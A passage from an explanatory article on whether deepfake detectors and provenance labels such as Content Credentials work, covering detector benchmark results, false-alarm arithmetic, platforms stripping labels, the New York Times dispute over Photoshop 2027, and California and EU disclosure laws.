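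The most direct test of detectors on election-year fakes comes from TrueMedia, the nonprofit that signed the Munich accord. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. They measured free, open-source detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher "fake" score than a random real item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Average AUC was 45 to 50 percent lower than on the older test sets, depending on the medium. One audio detector dropped from 1.00 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

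Commercial detectors did better. The best correctly classified 78 percent of videos, 82 percent of images and 89 percent of audio recordings. None reached 90 percent, the team's cautious estimate of trained human analysts' accuracy. The test was probably harder than everyday use, because people often sent files to TrueMedia that they couldn't judge themselves. But the audio score may be too high, because the team relied partly on commercial detectors to label difficult recordings.

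Newer tests show the same weakness. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, assembled 253,200 images, half of them real and half from 26 recent generators. Most of the 15 existing detectors they tested as released scored about 50 percent, no better than chance, and three of them caught at most 0.2 percent of the fakes. The team then trained detectors on a sample of the new images. The best, which the team had designed itself, scored 88.5 percent, but only 70 and 68 percent on two other collections of images. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports a similar gap for a detector called B-Free, which scored 98.9 percent on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 generator, and 72.1 percent on images from the recent GPT-Image-2.

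These results support Rao's description of an arms race, but they don't show that the problem is "insoluble". Retraining recovered much of the lost accuracy, so defenders can catch up with generators they know about. But they have to keep retraining, and in the meantime a forger can use a generator that the detector wasn't trained on.

Images that have circulated online are harder still to detect. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 systems on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images from news reports, fact-checks and social media posts, along with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real photographs accepted. Ten dedicated image detectors averaged 58 percent. The best system, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 79 percent, catching 60 percent of the fakes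 and wrongly flagging 1.6 percent of the real photographs. At least three quarters of the systems mistook 37 percent of the fakes for real.

General-purpose models did better partly because they could use knowledge of the world. Kimi K3, for example, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake, partly because the real sign had survived. But the models also relied on surrounding captions and watermarks. When the researchers cropped these out, the share of fakes the models caught fell by an average of 13 percentage points.

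### Why false alarms matter

Even a detector with a respectable score can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose a social network receives 1,000,000 images, of which 1 percent are fake, and runs a detector that is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds:

| | Flagged as fake | Passed as real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake images | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Real images | 99,000 | 891,000 | 990,000 |

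Only 9,000 of the 108,000 images the detector flags, about 8 percent, are fake. Real images are so much more common that a small error rate produces many mistakes. With Gemini's error rates from the test by Yu and colleagues, the network would flag 6,000 fakes, miss 4,000, and wrongly flag about 15,500 real images. *Déjà VAE* (2026) notes that a false accusation "can harm a real person".

This is a strong argument against running a detector on every upload and automatically labelling what it flags as fake, but a weaker one against giving detectors to journalists, who mostly check files that already look suspicious. If half of those files are fake, the same detector is correct for about 90 percent of the files it flags.

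### The case for using both

Unlike labels, detection doesn't need the faker's cooperation. Someone who makes a deepfake of a candidate has no reason to label it honestly, but a detector can still examine the file. Labels also can't prove that a candidate never gave a speech, because she can label only the ones she did give.

Labels are most useful in some cases where detectors fail. Yu and colleagues describe an edited photograph that someone submitted as proof of having cleared a fire hazard. AI had removed two parked vehicles, and none of the 24 detectors correctly classified both the original and the edit. An inspector who accepted only pictures signed by a trusted camera would not have needed a detector.

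Each method can also make the other more accurate. Suppose that 90 percent of the real images in the earlier example carried trusted credentials, far more than do today, and that none of the fakes did. The network could then run its detector on only the remaining 99,000 real images and 10,000 fakes. It would still catch 9,000 fakes but would wrongly flag 9,900 real images instead of 99,000, so almost half of its alarms would be correct.

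Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, argued in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (2025) that human judgment would no longer be enough and that protection would depend on both signed media, including C2PA tools, and forensic detectors. He has a stake in this, since his lab runs a detector, but people on the provenance side agree with him. Andrew Jenks of Microsoft, who then chaired the C2PA, told the CSIS audience that no single technique would be enough. Matt Turek of DARPA, the US military's research agency, recommended combining many detectors with provenance, so that a forger would have to defeat all of them. He said this could stop a person working alone but would not stop a capable government.

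Combining detectors can catch more fakes, but it can also raise more false alarms. Yu and colleagues found that Gemini caught 45 of the 94 fakes that all ten dedicated detectors had missed. But when they paired a dedicated detector with a general-purpose model and flagged any image that either one rejected, the pair beat the general-purpose model alone in only 35 of 80 combinations, because the extra false alarms often outweighed the extra fakes caught.

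Adobe accepts in principle that labels and detection should be combined. Parsons rejected detection as the answer but, in the same statement, called Content Credentials "part of the solution", and Adobe later signed an accord that endorsed both methods. Adobe differs from Lyu mainly over timing, because it told Warner it would use detectors once they were reliable. But a detector that isn't reliable enough to label every upload can still help a person decide which files to examine. Until Adobe uses one, its approach offers little protection against fakes whose makers leave off the label.

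## Do provenance labels work once content is shared?

A provenance label on an honest creator's image helps a viewer only if the camera or software attaches it, the site keeps and displays it, and the viewer notices it and judges the image better as a result. Losses compound across these stages. If software labeled 90 percent of AI images, platforms displayed half of those labels and one viewer in ten noticed them, fewer than 5 percent of people looking at AI images would notice a label.

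In January 2024 Dana Rao told Fortune that Adobe had made a lot of progress "on the capture side", meaning cameras, "but we need to get there on the consumption side", meaning news sites and social networks.

### Who writes labels?

When Rao spoke, Leica and Nikon had built Content Credentials into new cameras, and OpenAI had just agreed to add them to pictures from its DALL·E 3 generator. Jones (2024), in *Adobe says its war on deepfakes could help*, noted that The New York Times, the Associated Press and Reuters backed the project but showed no credentials on their own sites. Rao said this was because their photographers needed cameras that could sign their photos.

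Phones have since begun to matter more than professional cameras, because most bystanders film with them. Google's Pixel 10, released in 2025, signs every photograph taken in its built-in camera app, and Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds credentials to pictures edited with its AI tools. OpenAI attached credentials to videos from its Sora app, and Adobe extended automatic labels from Firefly to its main product lines in August 2026. Meta sits on the C2PA's steering committee, but its own generator, meta.ai, did not seem to add credentials in spring 2026, according to *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* from Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception.

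The Content Authenticity Initiative had signed up more than 2,000 companies by January 2024 and had over 4,500 members by April 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Why Photographers Should Care About the New Content Authenticity App* (2025). It now has more than 6,000. But membership is a poor guide to whether a company labels its content. Microsoft was a member in January 2024, when sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread on X. The news site 404 Media reported that people had made them with Microsoft Designer, where Content Credentials were optional.

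Indicator puts the number of labels already applied to AI content in the billions. But the liar's dividend depends on the share of genuine photographs that carry a credential, which neither Indicator's count nor the membership figures measure.

### What happens when someone uploads a labeled file?

In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that its credentials identified it as AI-generated, and posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings. The newspaper's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight stripped the credentials, so nobody who saw the clip could inspect its history. Only YouTube told viewers anything, and it did so by adding the words "Altered or synthetic content", without mentioning AI, to a description that people see only if they click to expand it.

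That test used only one video, but Indicator found much the same with a larger sample that month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent. TikTok labeled only videos from its own AI tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

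Indicator repeated the exercise in spring 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools:

| Platform | Share of AI content labeled, spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Whether a file received a label depended on the tool that made it, the device that uploaded it and the platform. Indicator compared the result to a slot machine.

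This was an easy test, because Indicator used well-known generators and did not try to hide where the files came from. The failures also seem to result more from platforms' priorities than from technical limits. Andy Parsons acknowledged to Indicator in 2025 that "display on platforms is inconsistent" and that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A platform that reads a credential at upload could show a notice even if it deletes the data when it later compresses the file.

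Both investigations tested labels on AI content, but Adobe's argument depends at least as much on credentials that show a photograph or video is real. Platforms do less with these. YouTube has offered a "Captured with a camera" notice since October 2024, but it works only if the creator used supported equipment and software, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024). This notice, too, appears in the expanded description.

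In May 2026 YouTube stopped relying only on labels and creators' honesty. The Washington Times (2026) reported that YouTube was rolling out a detector that looks for generative AI in videos and labels them if the creator has not. Creators can overrule the detector if they think it is wrong, but they can't remove a label if metadata shows that AI generated the whole video. YouTube therefore treats metadata as stronger evidence than its own detector, which is sensible because detectors produce false alarms. It also uses the detector on videos that lack this metadata, which Adobe has been reluctant to do.

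### Do people judge better when they see a label?

A label can inform people who look at it. Arosha Bandara of Britain's Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labeling content as AI-generated was an effective way to tell people it was fake.

The closest test of Adobe's own idea is *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), which Parsons wrote with Kevin Feng, Amy Zhang and others. In an online experiment, 595 people in the United States and Britain judged pictures and videos of the kind shared on social media. Provenance information often made people doubt deceptive items, especially when it revealed that someone had combined several pictures into one. But when the provenance record was incomplete or invalid, some participants also stopped believing honest items, because they confused the reliability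 of the record with the truth of the picture. This mistake could often harm honest photographers, since a website can invalidate a credential just by shrinking a photograph.

AI labels can also make people trust honest work less. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi asked almost 5,000 people in the same two countries to rate news headlines. People rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "False" label. The size of the effect may differ for photographs, but a newspaper would worry about any loss of trust.

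Labels may also affect how people judge unlabeled content. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that putting fact-checking warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. If AI labels work the same way, labeling some fakes on Instagram would make people slightly more likely to believe the fakes it misses.

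Adobe wants people to doubt content that carries no label. But Content Credentials can mark both AI content and genuine photographs, so a viewer who finds none has no obvious way to know whether to trust the content or doubt it.

Even a label that people read and believe may not undo the harm. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many participants relied on the confession when they judged the person, even though the researchers had told them beforehand that the video was fake.

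Participants in all of these experiments were shown the content and asked to judge it, so the results cannot show how many people would notice a small icon while scrolling, which is the question Narayen called unsolved.

### The Photoshop 2027 dispute

The New York Times had helped Adobe start the CAI, but in November 2026, because of the labels, it emailed its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 or later updates to it on assignments for the paper. The Verge reported the email on 24 November, and a Times spokesperson confirmed the restriction, according to Editor & Publisher's *New York Times tells photographers to avoid latest Photoshop over AI concerns*.

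Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026) reports the email's two reasons: photographers may not realize when the new features are using AI, and pictures edited with those features can end up with metadata that labels them as AI-made. The Times allows its photographers minimal color adjustments and says it does not retouch or digitally manipulate photographs. An AI label on a front-page picture would seem to contradict that promise, even if the photographer had changed nothing important.

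The same kind of label covers very different edits. Suppose one photographer uses a generative tool to erase a speck of dust from the sky, and another uses one to add a thousand people to a campaign rally. The metadata that Adobe attaches automatically can record the program, the AI model, the time, a unique identifier, and whether AI generated the whole picture or modified it. Both photographs would count as modified. An editor could not tell from those details how much of the picture changed or whether its meaning did.

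Websites can simplify the record further. In June 2024 a photographer complained on Adobe's forum that Instagram was labeling real photographs "Made with AI", in a post titled *Meta tags images as "Made with AI" if You Use Gen Fill*. The photographer had used Photoshop's Generative Fill only for edits such as removing a blemish or extending a background to fit Instagram's format. Meta soon changed the label to "AI info".

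Parsons had told the Senate that the remedy for bare "AI" labels was a record of the edits. Photoshop can produce one, but only if the user switches it on. It adds a separate AI label automatically, and the user can't switch that off. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026) describes someone who had disabled Content Credentials in Lightroom, another Adobe photo editor, but still found the AI label in the exported files. A forum moderator replied that Adobe had designed it that way. A photo can therefore carry the label that makes people suspicious of an edit without the history that would explain it.

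This is a recent change. Content Credentials were optional in Photoshop in early 2024. As late as March 2026, a contributor to the forum thread *Will Content Credentials ever be optional* reported that a picture made with Generative Fill carried no credential if he exported it with the setting off.

In its "Generative AI content labeling FAQ", Adobe attributes the automatic metadata to new laws, naming the California AI Transparency Act and the EU AI Act, and says that under them users cannot disable it for "qualifying" content. Adobe says the rule covers only generative tools, "not traditional AI-powered features". It also says that it adds no visible label by itself and that other companies' platforms decide what to show. Adobe had not answered The Verge's questions about the dispute when the site published its report.

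If Adobe's description is right, the new version shouldn't cause problems for a Times photographer who adjusts the color and crops the frame. But The Verge suggested that even older features such as automated selection might now count as AI. The FAQ doesn't list which tools count, so it doesn't settle the question.

Whether an edit gets a label can also depend on a setting within a single tool. CAPA's *AI Tool Guidelines* (September 2025), written for Canadian photographers, listed Photoshop's Remove tool as safe when its generative option was off, along with the Clone Stamp and the Spot Healing Brush. Generative Fill and Generative Expand added credentials. In the thread *Photoshop forcing Content Credentials on ALL exports* (2026), a volunteer expert on Adobe's forum said that once the label is added, it stays even if the user deletes the part that AI made. The expert also said that users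 had asked Adobe for one switch to disable every generative feature.

Such a switch would address most of the Times's complaint without weakening the labels. The paper's own remedy, banning a whole version of Photoshop, is cruder and may not work completely. Adobe began adding the metadata in August, so generative tools in Photoshop 2026 may write it too. Adobe is right that a news photograph altered with generative AI should carry a label. But a disclosure system meant to reward honest makers fails careful photographers if they can trigger the label without knowing it.

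### What the law requires

Two sets of rules took effect in August 2026. The California dates below come from Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The European dates account for the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act described in Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

| From | Who must act | What they must do |
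|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | California: providers of generative AI with more than a million monthly users | Embed a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio; offer users a visible one; provide a free tool that checks whether their own system made a file |
| 2 August 2026 | EU: providers of AI systems that reach the market from that date | Mark AI output in a machine-readable way |
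| 2 December 2026 | EU: providers of systems already on the market before August | Meet the same marking duty |
| 1 January 2027 | California: large online platforms | Detect provenance data in content and show it clearly to users |
| 1 January 2028 | California: makers of cameras and recorders | Let users include provenance disclosures in what they capture, by default |

The amendment postponed the EU marking duty only for existing systems. Since 2 August, a separate EU rule has required professional users of AI, both individuals and companies, to disclose their deepfakes. Fines under the EU rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). California can seek $5,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a new one.

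California's rules largely support Adobe's explanation for the missing off switch. They require a hidden disclosure of the AI system, its version and the date, which closely matches the metadata Adobe adds. European law is less strict about small edits. According to Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*, the marking duty excludes AI that assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the material it is given. Erasing the speck of dust might well be exempt. Morgan Lewis's summary of the California law mentions no such exemption, so Adobe may be applying the stricter rule everywhere, or it may prefer to label too much rather than too little.

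The California rules may also have changed since the summer. In August, legislators were considering one bill to drop the million-user threshold and another to revise the platforms' duties, including how they preserve provenance data when a user downloads a file.

### Can the law supply the step Narayen left to consumers?

Narayen expected public education to create demand for labels. California's law relies much less on demand because it requires platforms to check the file and show the result. Browsers took a similar approach to unencrypted pages. The requirement also addresses the weakness that the Post and Indicator found. David Evan Harris, who helped write the law, told Indicator that its results confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". He has an interest in that conclusion, but a best score of 67 percent after years of promises is good evidence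 for it.

California did not require platforms to show provenance marks until two months after the 2026 midterms, although Adobe and other large AI providers had to mark their output for the last three months of the campaign. European law leaves a similar gap because its marking and disclosure duties apply to those who provide or use AI systems, not to social networks that only carry other people's pictures.

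Even if platforms displayed labels better, people could still ignore or misread them. A platform that complies fully with the law could put the same "AI" label on a photo with a speck of dust erased and a photo with an invented crowd, and the experiments suggest that people would then trust the honest photo somewhat less. Lawmakers can require labels, but labels will help voters only if they distinguish edits that matter from those that don't.

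Makers who ignore the rules are a harder problem. The California law reaches beyond the largest companies by requiring a provider to revoke a business's license to its AI within 96 hours of learning that the business has disabled the hidden disclosure. That works against a company with a license to lose, but it does little about an anonymous forger who downloads a free model, removes the code that writes the label and runs the model at home. China goes further by forbidding anyone to maliciously remove or forge an AI label and requiring platforms to check metadata for labels, but the authorities still have to find whoever broke the rule.

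The forger can also post a screenshot of a labeled picture, which won't carry the original's credential. Unless the platform can recover the credential from a watermark or fingerprint, it will have no provenance data to display, and the fake will look like any other unlabeled picture.
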